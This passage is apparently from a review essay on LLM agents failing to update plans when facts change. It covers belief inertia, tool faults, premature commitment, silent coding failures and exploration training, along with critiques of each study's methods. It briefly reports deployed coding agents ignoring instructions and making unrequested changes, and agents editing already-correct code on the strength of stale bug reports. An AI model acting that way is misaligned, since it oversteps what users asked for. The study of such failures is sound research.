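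The paper's example of acting on outdated information is less convincing. An agent looked up a farm's irrigation schedule, learned that no such schedule existed, and tried more than 20 other names for it. The record doesn't show that a schedule had ever existed, so the agent's belief was unfounded from the start, not outdated. Still, the agent should have considered that there was no schedule and that it might have to create one.

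Other people and agents can change too. According to *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), LLM agents often continue with an obsolete plan after a teammate has visibly changed strategy. An agent can form a correct belief about its teammate and still do redundant work because it doesn't revise its plan. It then succeeds at the first two steps but fails at the third.

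Agents can also discard too much after a change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives them tools with uninformative names, makes some calls fail at random, and changes how the tools behave during the session. The agents must distinguish random failures from lasting changes without relearning everything. They often search exhaustively even when what they have already learned points to the next step. This resembles a bandit algorithm that resets all its estimates after detecting one change.

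### Belief inertia

An agent can also see a new fact and fail to take it into account. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in text-based simulations of household tasks and science experiments. In one example, an agent looking for a knife reaches a countertop and reads that there is a knife on it, but then reasons that it still needs to find one and searches somewhere else. The researchers report that neglecting observations like this is a predominant failure in unsuccessful runs of ALFWorld, a household benchmark.

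To measure what an agent believes, they add a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is there a knife on the countertop?", and read the model's internal scores for the two answers. Some questions favour one answer whatever the history, so they subtract the result for the same question with no history. The measure is

true belief value = *y* × [(yes − no, with history) − (yes − no, without history)]

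where *y* is 1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Suppose there is a knife, and "yes" scores 1.0 lower than "no" with the history and 0.4 lower without it. The value is −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6. A negative value means the agent's belief is wrong, and a larger negative value suggests more confidence in the wrong belief.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglect, in which the agent ignored an observation, and measured the relevant belief at three points. The value was near zero before the agent acted. It became strongly negative after the agent acted but before it saw the result, so the agent had already formed a wrong expectation. Seeing the result raised the value slightly but left it below zero. The researchers call this failure to update *belief inertia*. Because they selected only cases of neglect, the values don't show how often belief inertia occurs in general.

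The researchers then added a correct description of the world to the agent's history. The agent's beliefs became correct and it completed more tasks, which suggests that it could do the tasks once it had the right facts. However, if the description included facts beyond the observation the agent had neglected, those extra facts may explain some of the improvement.

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the agent write three things before it chooses an action: what it expected its last action to do, how that compares with what happened, and a new summary of the world. With EVU, the agent in the example would write that it expected to find no knife, that the countertop has one, and that it should now pick it up.

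The table shows success rates on task settings that the trained models had not seen:

| Agent | Benchmark | Without EVU | With EVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with *ReAct* | ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted with *ReAct* | ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | ScienceWorld | 13.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) | ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
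| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) | ScienceWorld | 52.8% | 70.8% |

Across all tests, EVU raised success by an average of 3.3 percentage points when the researchers only prompted the model to use the method and 10.4 points when they trained it to. The largest gains came from small models with special training, so the DeepSeek results are a better guide to what a prompt alone can do.

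Extra reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gain. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek wrote more when it had to reflect several times than it did with EVU, but it succeeded in only 46.3% of tasks, slightly below its 47.6% with plain *ReAct*, so rereading the same context didn't help. Part of the gain might come from EVU replacing the long history with a short summary, but agents that wrote a summary without first comparing prediction and result did worse than agents that used EVU.

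Wang and colleagues argue that predicting an outcome before seeing it reveals when the outcome is surprising. In their formulas, however, the model already has the new observation in its input when it writes the prediction, so it could adjust the prediction to fit, which weakens their explanation. Asking for the prediction before the action would be a stricter test. They also didn't introduce outside changes to the environment, so their results concern how agents take in new facts, not how they recover when the world changes.

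### Changes that ordinary work does not reveal

Some changes produce no discrepancy until it is too late to prepare for them. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, studied simulated robots whose motors can lose strength. If a robot's current task doesn't use the weakened motor, its observations are the same as they would be with a healthy one. Neither more data from that task nor better statistical change detection can reveal the fault, so the robot has to test the motor deliberately to find it.

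In these experiments, the robot can run a small number of tests before it learns its next task. It first looks for a weakened motor, then estimates how much strength the motor has left. For each possible task, it prepares adjusted motor controls and calculates a performance level that it will probably exceed with them. If this level is too low, it uses a safe fallback instead.

Each test compares the robot's movement with two predictions. If a healthy joint should move 10 units and one with 35% of its strength should move 3.5, a movement of 6 units is 4/6.5 of the way from the healthy prediction to the faulty one. The method therefore estimates that the motor has lost 4/6.5 of 65%, or 40%, of its strength, leaving about 60%. The robot uses this estimate only if the test result is more likely with a fault than without one, because ordinary noise could otherwise make a healthy motor look weak.

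In one comparison, this method found 76% of the faults, against 60% for the best alternative. In another, it found 20% of the faults when the robot could run two tests and 48% when it could run four.

Finding more faults didn't always improve performance. On a simulated humanoid, the new method found only 16.5% of faults and a competing method found 24%, but every method scored about 0.99 on later tasks. The missed faults evidently had little effect on those tasks. On the two-legged Walker2d robot, the new method found slightly fewer faults than two competitors but performed better afterwards (0.99 against 0.96), probably because it estimated the remaining strength more accurately.

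The rule that screens out noise increased the robot's use of its fallback from 15% of cases to 64%, but reduced the share of cases in which performance fell below the promised level only from 29% to 27%.

These agents are control programs, not language models, but the problem doesn't depend on the kind of agent. For example, an import agent that may need a backup server later should test its login there while the main server is still available.

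### When an assumption was false from the start

An agent's plan can also fail because it relied on something that was never true. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. The agent is given the task but not its constraints, of which there are about 41 per task in the main test. Roughly half are about the house ("there is no iron") and half are about the user (who might worry about tools that produce high heat).

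A simulated user reveals a constraint only when the agent proposes a plan that violates it, and the agent then proposes another plan. The run ends when a plan meets every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when two turns in a row produce neither a valid plan nor a newly revealed constraint. Language models also grade each plan from 1 to 5 on feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. To succeed, the final plan must meet every constraint and average at least 4 on each measure.

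| Model | Final plan met every constraint | Final plan was also good enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 14% |

Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures came from settling for a plan that met the constraints but wasn't good enough. This happened in 57% of tasks, while in another 9% it failed to meet the constraints. For example, leaving a wrinkled suit hanging in a room overnight requires no iron or heat, but it may not remove the wrinkles.

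The more successful models also uncovered more constraints per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models proposed more varied plans, each of which could reveal something new. The correlation is strong (about 0.9), but it is based on only ten models and doesn't prove that variety caused their success.

When the researchers gave models feedback on weak plans, about 10% more became good enough. But the share of plans that met every constraint fell by about 20% for the two commercial models and 40% for the two open ones. The models often addressed the latest complaint by breaking a rule they had previously followed.

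The simulated user tells the agent exactly what is wrong, so this benchmark mainly tests revision. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) make the agent work out the problem for itself. They take a successful command-line run, identify an assumption it relied on, such as where a file is or how a tool behaves, and change the environment to make that assumption false. The goal stays the same and the task remains solvable. Agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks. They often encountered evidence of the change but failed to diagnose its cause and revise their strategy.

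### When a source of information fails

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, which has 400 basic tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task requires a chain of tool calls, such as looking up a price, converting it to another currency and emailing the result. At a chosen point, one tool fails in one of four ways.

A visible fault returns an error message, such as "Gateway Timeout". A hidden fault returns an answer in the right format with nonsensical content, such as a negative number of items or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. The researchers designed these answers so that an agent could spot them using common sense alone. Either kind of fault can affect a single call or last for the rest of the run. The agent only has to try again after a temporary fault, but after a permanent one it has to use another tool or, if there is none, stop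 and report the problem.

The researchers tested nine models with and without a warning that tools might fail. The recovery rate is the share of faults the agent encountered and then handled properly, whether or not it completed the whole task. With the warning, the average rates were:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Hidden | 28% | 18% |

This comparison gives the clearest evidence of where agents fail. Repeating the call fixes both visible and hidden temporary faults, so most of the 54-point difference between them probably comes from agents not noticing the hidden ones. Visible faults are easy to notice, so the 43-point difference between temporary and permanent ones comes mainly from agents choosing the wrong response. Agents are therefore weakest at noticing hidden faults and at revising their approach after visible ones.

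The separation isn't perfect, because some failures on hidden faults occur after the agent has noticed the fault. In one recorded run, an agent recognised that the data was corrupt and still passed it to the next tool.

Zhu and colleagues also measure recovery cost. If an agent succeeds, its cost is 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls used), so an agent that takes eight calls when four would do has a cost of 0.5. If it fails, the cost is 1. The average cost exceeded 0.7 for permanent hidden faults, which they interpret as a sign that agents made many unnecessary calls. But most of those runs failed and received a cost of 1 regardless of how many calls they made, so the average mostly reflects the success rate.

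The success rate also depended on the available alternatives. When a tool failed permanently and another could directly replace it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70% of tasks after the warning. It succeeded in 35% when it had to switch to a different sequence of tools. When there was no alternative and the right response was to stop, it succeeded in 21%, because it usually carried on or gave up incorrectly.

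### What the benchmarks leave unmeasured

None of these results gives a rate for misdiagnosis, the second step. AdaPlanBench states the violated constraint, and many of ToolMaze's error messages name the problem ("Tool Permanently Removed"). Hui and colleagues and Singh and colleagues describe agents that misjudged the cause, but their descriptions can't show whether misjudging the cause is more common than failing to notice the change. Researchers could measure the rate of misdiagnosis by asking the agent to name the cause and comparing its answer with the change they introduced.

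The fourth step needs a different method. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) finds the first point in a recorded run where the agent has a complete answer, then replays its commands up to that point in a fresh environment to see whether the answer is right. This can distinguish between an agent that never checks its answer, one whose check misses an error, and one that finds an error but can't repair it. In the vaccine run, the answer was complete when the second vehicle left, and the agent never started a check.

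The success rates above also come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they probably understate how often the strongest models of late 2026 succeed. The newer models' high scores on ARC-AGI-3 can't show by how much, because its games don't test how a player handles a change.

### Commitment, lost context or lack of skill

An agent that keeps its old plan after the facts change may be too committed to it, may have lost track of the new facts, or may be unable to make a better plan. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the agent recovers.

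Repeating the known facts to an agent can show whether it has lost track of them. Liu and colleagues listed every known constraint for the agent at each turn. The share of plans that met all the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15%, so the models had lost track of some constraints. But the share that were also good enough rose by less than 3% for three of the four models, which suggests that these models mainly struggled to make good plans.

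A warning tests whether the agent could have coped if it had been on its guard. These are the success rates of two models in ToolMaze when a fault was hidden and temporary:

| Model | No fault | Fault, no warning | Fault, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 6% | 28% |

The warning prompted the models to consider whether each answer made sense, but didn't identify the wrong one. Gemini's success rate rose sixfold, so it was often able to recover but hadn't done so without the warning. Lost context is unlikely to explain the failures, because the nonsensical answer had only just arrived. The models apparently treated their tools' answers as correct, which is a form of commitment to an assumption. Even with the warning, they did much worse than when there was no fault.

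A permanent warning might also cause needless checking. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs that contained a fault, so their results don't show how often a warned agent would reject a good answer or repeat a call for no reason.

A more direct test of commitment would be to stop the run just after the change and give a short summary of the known facts to a new agent that has never seen the old plan. If the new agent succeeds where the original fails, the original had enough information and the task was within the model's ability. The cause could still be either the old plan or the long history around it. To separate these, a third agent could receive the same summary with the old plan added. If an import agent given the plan goes back to rewriting the parser, while the one without it tests the login, the plan itself stops the agent from investigating.

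## What recorded runs and internal states reveal

The import agent's transcript can't show exactly when the agent settled on its file-format theory, because a model may settle on a theory before writing anything that depends on it. Researchers have looked inside models for earlier signs of commitment, and have searched large collections of recorded runs for its effects.

### Comparing hidden states across runs

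As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Mehta and Datta use hidden states to test whether repeated runs on the same question have converged by a given step. They call this convergence *representational commitment*.

They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, as a *ReAct* agent on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires an agent to find and combine facts. Half were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and half needed at least two searches. The agent attempted each question ten times, with enough randomness for the runs to differ. At each step, the researchers recorded the hidden state for the last piece of text the agent wrote, a list of 8,192 numbers. For each question, they then averaged the cosine similarity over all 45 pairs of runs:

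similarity of runs *i* and *j* = (**h**ᵢ · **h**ⱼ) / (|**h**ᵢ| |**h**ⱼ|)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

The measure of how much behaviour varied was the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. This gives 0.04 if half the runs take 12 steps and half take 13, and 0.67 if half take 5 and half take 25.

Across the 94 questions with enough data, runs with more similar hidden states at step 4, in a middle layer, tended to vary less in length (correlation −0.35). Similarity accounted for only about 12% of the differences between questions in how much run length varied. The negative association was absent at the first two steps and weaker at step 5 than at step 4. Mehta and Datta tested 55 combinations of step and layer, and the step 4 result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

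The association also appeared in other models and on StrategyQA, a second set of questions:

| Model | Questions | Step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium | HotpotQA | 5 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | −0.83 |

The researchers predicted the direction of the association before these replications, but they chose which layers and steps to report after seeing the results, so the larger correlations are probably somewhat inflated.

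They also built a monitor that uses three partial runs to predict whether a question's full runs will vary a lot. Its mean AUROC was 0.81 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.94). AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 0.81 appears to come from an easier test that leaves out the middle 60% of questions. On that test, the best Llama monitor using all ten runs scored 0.97, but the same features scored only 0.73 when all questions were included.

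### What similar hidden states can't establish

Two runs that have read the same page tend to have similar hidden states and take similar next steps, even if neither has committed to anything. In the Llama runs on HotpotQA, the similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for that similarity, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Anyone monitoring these runs could therefore have compared search results instead, without access to the model's internals.

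The association also came entirely from the easy questions. It was −0.57 for those and −0.02 for the hard ones, where a warning would be most useful.

Similarity also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on the 62 questions the agent usually got right, and 0.93 on 21 questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer. The two groups overlapped, so an agent can look equally settled whether it is right or wrong. But some of those 21 answers may have been marked wrong unfairly. Under a looser scoring rule in a later experiment, the standard agent was consistently wrong on only four of the 100 questions.

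Most importantly, the method can't show that a commitment was premature, as Mehta and Datta acknowledge. It compares separate runs and doesn't detect whether, within a single run, the agent ignored evidence that should have changed its conclusion.

### Telling an agent to commit

Mehta and Datta also tried to cause commitment. They copied each run after its third step and continued the copies in three ways. Some copies received no extra text, some received an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy and not start over, and some received filler of the same length as that instruction, which told the agent to continue as it normally would.

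| Added text | Variability in run length | Similarity at step 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.922 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.132 | 0.979 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 0.995 | 90.8% |

Runs with the instruction varied 28% less than runs with the filler, but more than half of that difference arose because the filler runs varied more than the standard agent's. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was 15%, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction didn't improve accuracy either, although the standard agent left little room for improvement. With the instruction, the agent still got all four questions wrong that the standard agent consistently got wrong.

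Adding identical filler text to every run made hidden states more similar but behaviour, if anything, more variable, whereas more similar hidden states usually accompany more consistent behaviour. Shared text can evidently make hidden states more alike without making the agent more settled.

### Coding agents that repeat their mistakes

An operator who can't see an agent's hidden states might run it several times and trust an answer it repeats. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, tested how safe this is on 50 real software bugs. Four models each attempted every bug five times, and a patch counted as working if it passed the project's own tests.

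| Model | Submitted a patch | Fixed the bug | Bugs with five failed patches | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 29 |

For most bugs, either all five attempts worked or none did. When all five attempts at a bug produce a submission and every submission fails, Mehta calls it a *silent semantic failure*, because nothing crashes and every run looks finished. These bugs account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's.

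In one case, a software library was silently converting users' data to another type, and the right fix was to delete the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same error in about seven steps. Running either model again would only have made the wrong interpretation look more reliable.

Mehta argues that agents repeat the same misreading rather than fail at random. As evidence, he reports that GPT-5's failed patches for the same bug had a text similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches to different bugs. That baseline is weak because any two patches to the same code will share some text. Across all 50 bugs, including those it fixed, GPT-5's patches for the same bug had an average similarity of 0.29. If both figures use the same measure, its failed patches were no more alike than its patches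 overall. The case above is better evidence of a shared misreading, but it is only one case.

Shorter runs were somewhat more likely to be silent failures (a correlation of −0.26). Mehta attributes this to models settling on a wrong interpretation early. But the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the models, because the calculation pools all four, and GPT-5 and Llama 4 had both the shortest runs and the most silent failures.

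Asking agents to think first didn't help much. When the agents had to state their understanding of the bug before editing, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, although the number of bugs with five failed patches fell from 19 to 16.

Mehta also gave agents reports of ten bugs he had already fixed. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find that it was gone and change nothing. Every model edited the already correct code in at least 60% of its 50 runs. These agents treated the bug report as true when a test could have shown it was out of date.

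### Confidence before the reasoning ends

A model can also settle on an answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they asked the model several times for an immediate answer and recorded how often it matched its final one. If 95% of the immediate answers match before any reasoning, the reasoning probably did little to produce the final answer.

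They classed reasoning as prematurely confident when agreement did not rise steadily, meaning that its rank correlation with position was below 0.4. They then had another language model count logical flaws in the reasoning of two models with 32 billion parameters:

| Questions | Flaws with premature confidence | Flaws with gradual confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
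| Law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The headline figure of 2.8 therefore comes from one benchmark, and on two of the others the difference was small.

A rank correlation is also an imperfect measure of early commitment. Agreement that climbs steadily from 92% to 100% has a perfect rank correlation and counts as gradual, even though the answer was nearly settled at the start. Gai and colleagues also checked a second measure that accounts for the level of confidence, and it classified over 87% of cases the same way.

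Some of the flaws may be the auditing model's own mistakes. In the paper's main example, the question asks which idea a man called James might *not* like. The audited model reasons that he would probably favour option D and then chooses option A. This reasoning supports rejecting D, but Gai and colleagues treat the choice as a contradiction.

They also trained models to build confidence gradually. On a set of hard arithmetic puzzles, a small model reached 19% accuracy with ordinary training and 61% with the new method. The new method also rewarded partial progress on failed attempts, but penalising early confidence without this reward still raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. This is better evidence than the flaw counts that early confidence does harm. On easier puzzles, the full method raised accuracy by only 2 points.

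These models had no tools, so they could not gather new facts while they reasoned. The results are about settling on an answer before thinking a problem through, which is different from settling on one before gathering enough evidence. An import agent could reason carefully from two logs, become confident only gradually, and still never test the login.

### Errors that agents correct unaided

Agents correct many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs and identified 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 (52%) without outside help. They corrected 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors on the desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

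Correction was usually quick, with a median of two steps on the computer tasks and three on the web tasks, but the slowest took 78 steps. These times include only errors that the agents eventually corrected, so an operator can't use them to decide how long to wait before concluding that an agent is stuck.

In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the mistake on the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. An error like this is visible on the next screen, but an agent with a wrong theory about a failed import may see no sign of its mistake for thirty actions. The overall recovery rate combines both kinds of error, so it probably overstates how often agents recover from a wrong theory.

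Agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18% when they corrected some, and 21% when they corrected none. Correcting errors surely helps, but easier tasks are also easier to recover in and to finish. After recovering from one error, agents corrected 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned, though some types of error may be easy to correct every time.

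*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested whether making a new plan helps small models on 104 tasks on live websites. When an agent repeatedly failed at part of its plan, it could either continue from its last success or start again with a new plan. One round of replanning raised GPT-5-nano's success substantially, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The experiment had no group that retried the old plan, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

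Poor plans weren't the main problem for these agents, and reconsidering a plan helps little when an agent can't carry out even a good one. With a plan based on human experts' annotations, GPT-5-nano still completed only 36% of tasks. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and it sometimes repeated an action that had already failed.

### Deployed coding agents

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from developers' ordinary work with coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and to label the cause of each.

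The label "premature action" means that the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project. It applied to 11% of the episodes, or about 1,800. It was also the most common cause of misdiagnosed technical problems, at 41%. For example, some agents treated a build failure in a particular file as a cache problem and acted as if they had confirmed it.

These figures are rough. The labels for causes matched the researchers' judgement only 72% of the time, and 27% of episodes had no identifiable cause. The 11% is a share of complaints, not of all sessions, and the data leave out mistakes that developers fixed without complaining or never noticed. None of the labels covers gathering information for too long, so the study can't compare that error with premature commitment.

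Agents corrected themselves in 3% of the few episodes with a visible resolution. This is consistent with the 52% that Duan and colleagues found, because errors that agents fix before anyone objects aren't counted as episodes.

Most sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied some of Tang and colleagues' sessions, went reasonably well. A language model gave 87.5% of them a success rating of 50 or more. In the 50 worst sessions, the most common problems were that the user interrupted before the agent had produced anything useful and that the agent did unrelated work.

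*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports misbehaviour in 29% of about 43,000 runs by the company's coding agents. Its categories of misbehaviour are ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and failed tool calls. It has no category for premature commitment, so an agent that efficiently carried out the wrong repair might not be counted.

Nanda and colleagues also built a system that watches for these problems and sends the agent advice. After one piece of advice, 91% of agents recovered, but this figure overstates the effect because some had already recovered by the time the advice arrived. A better estimate comes from a comparison in which the system monitored two randomly chosen groups but advised only one. It detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks on the group without advice and 15.1% on the group with it. In a separate randomised trial on live traffic, the system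 reduced the number of times engineers had to step in per session by 4.2%.

All these logs come from coding agents. For research agents, the evidence of premature commitment still comes from benchmarks.

### Would another observation have changed the outcome?

Suppose a company has records of 200 import repairs. Agents that tested the login succeeded 80% of the time, and the others succeeded 50% of the time. It seems that testing the login helps, but the same figures could arise if it made no difference at all:

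| | Tested the login | Did not test it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear error message | 72 of 80 succeeded (90%) | 18 of 20 succeeded (90%) |
| Vague error message | 8 of 20 succeeded (40%) | 32 of 80 succeeded (40%) |
| All repairs | 80 of 100 succeeded (80%) | 50 of 100 succeeded (50%) |

In this invented example, a clear message both prompts agents to test the login and makes the repair easier. An analyst could correct for this by recording how clear each message was. But an agent's choice to investigate also depends on some of the many differences between tasks that nobody records. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a useful check can appear harmful if agents investigate more when a task is hard.

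A record also can't show what an agent would have done after reading a log it never opened. The agent might have misread the log, as many agents in the cloud-diagnosis studies misread evidence they already had.

To find out, researchers can copy a run at the point where the agent commits, then add one more observation to some copies and an uninformative observation of the same length to the rest. If 70% of the import agents succeed after seeing the login test and 30% succeed without it, the observation caused the difference. Mehta and Datta copied runs this way, but they added instructions rather than evidence. They also propose holding the retrieved documents fixed while letting the reasoning vary. That would help separate the effects of reasoning from those of retrieval, but it wouldn't measure the value of an additional document.

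The added observation must also be one the agent could reasonably have expected. If a researcher who already knows the cause inserts the one log line that reveals it, the researcher learns only whether the agent can use decisive evidence. The fair test is to run the login check across many similar failures, including ones where it finds nothing, and compare the average gain with the resources the call uses.

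## Trials of training agents to judge when they know enough

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) taught a small language model when to stop asking questions by training it on pairs of conversations that differ in only one answer.

### Two conversations that differ by one answer

In their main experiment, one model questions a simulated patient. A second model reads the conversation after each answer and decides whether to continue or stop. When it stops, a third model gives a diagnosis. CaRT trains only the second model, in five steps:

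1. Find the decisive answer. The researchers cut each recorded conversation after every answer and had the diagnostic model make 50 diagnoses from what it knew so far. They looked for an answer that raised the share of correct diagnoses by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Replace it. GPT-4o asks a different final question, and tries again until fewer than 30% of the diagnoses are correct.
3. Label the original conversation "stop" and the altered one "continue".
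4. Have GPT-4o write a reason for each decision.
5. Fine-tune the model on both conversations, along with earlier points in other conversations where it should also continue.

In one example from the paper, the right diagnosis is a panic attack (the dialogue and percentages here are invented). The patient reports chest pain and a racing heart. The third question is about how the attacks develop, and the patient says they peak within ten minutes, bring a fear of dying and then pass. Correct diagnoses rise from 20% to 80%, so the model should stop asking questions. In the altered conversation, the third question is about recent travel, and correct diagnoses stay at 20%. Both conversations are the same length, so the model has to learn from what the patient said.

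Without such pairs, a model can learn to use the length of a conversation as a shortcut for deciding when to stop. In three sample conversations, a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient said. A model trained on the pairs was most likely to stop when the patient gave the decisive answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the CaRT model, which has 3 billion parameters, on 261 new conversations of 20 questions each. They compared it with a rule that always stops after the same number of questions, set to match the model's average. The untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as this rule, so their choice of when to stop added almost nothing. The CaRT model did better than the rule. Its lead was smaller on skin diseases, a specialty it had not trained on, and the other two models did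 worse than the rule there.

In mathematics, the model decides when to stop reasoning and answer. Changing one reasoning step often made little difference, so the researchers created the pairs by removing longer stretches. On AIME 2025, a competition for American students, the CaRT model was more accurate than the untrained model and wrote less.

### What the pairs and the written reasons add

When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method, the pairs turned out to matter most. The evidence for the written reasons is mixed. In one test, models had to stop on original conversations and continue on altered ones. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to make the same decision from each model's internal state:

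| Model | Correct decisions by the model | Correct decisions by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57% | 58% |
| Trained on pairs without reasons | 85% | 65% |
| Trained on pairs with reasons | 66% | 77% |

The researchers conclude that reasons help the model form internal representations that generalise better. However, they tested the classifier on only about 30 conversations, and the 95% intervals for the two trained models overlap heavily (47–79% and 60–89%). Adding reasons also made the model's own decisions much less accurate on this test, although it improved the model's timing in full conversations.

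The method uses a narrow definition of knowing enough. Only 51 of the 261 test conversations contained an answer that raised success by 50 points, so in most of them no single answer marked the time to stop. The definition also depends on the diagnostic model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a better one might need fewer questions. In a version trained further with reinforcement learning, the model received a reward for stopping whenever success was at least 50%. That threshold ignores the harm a wrong diagnosis would do, although the value of another question depends on that harm.

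CaRT also takes the questions as given, so a model can only stop or wait for a better question. *PCQC* (2026) trains the questioner by comparing individual questions with alternatives. It averaged 63.1% accuracy on four medical benchmarks, compared with 58.7% for training that rewarded only the final diagnosis, and used 33.1% fewer questions.

### Rewarding exploration itself

*Look Before You Leap* trains agents to explore an environment before they know their task. It measures exploration checkpoint coverage, the share of checkpoints that an agent finds. Checkpoints are discoverable facts that the researchers take from the simulator's internal records. They include places, objects and actions that work, such as opening a drawer.

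The researchers gave agents up to 100 steps and no task in three text-based environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They then gave each agent's notes to an untrained Qwen3-4B and measured how its success on tasks changed:

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained only on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
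| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks made it explore less, probably because an agent rewarded only for finishing gains nothing by opening a drawer it doesn't need. In one bedroom, an agent trained this way declared its exploration complete after one step. An agent also trained to explore took 49 steps in the same room, reached 87% coverage and learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

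To teach exploration, the researchers used coverage as the reward. The agent explores the same environment eight times, and training compares each run with the group:

advantage = (coverage of this run − average coverage) / standard deviation

If the eight runs average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a run that covers 60% has an advantage of 2, and training makes its actions more likely. Task runs use the same formula, but the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers trained on five task runs for each exploration run.

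The trained agents then attempted tasks either directly or after an exploration phase, a procedure the paper calls explore-then-act. These are Qwen3-4B's average success rates:

| Training | Direct | After exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixed | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on a mix of exploration and task runs, combined with an exploration phase, beat task-only training without that phase by 5.6 points. The training alone accounted for 3.3 points and the exploration phase for 2.3, though the phase also gave the agent extra actions. Too much exploration in training lowered success. On household tasks, agents trained with five exploration runs for each task run had a success rate of 73.2% after exploring, compared with 84.3% for task-only training.

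The trained models in these tests had only 4 to 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, explored thoroughly when asked to, even without this training. The results show that task-only training can narrow a small agent's behaviour, but they don't establish that the strongest models need training to explore. The reward also requires a list of everything worth finding, which is available in a simulator but not on a company's live server.

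### Altered homes and short explorations

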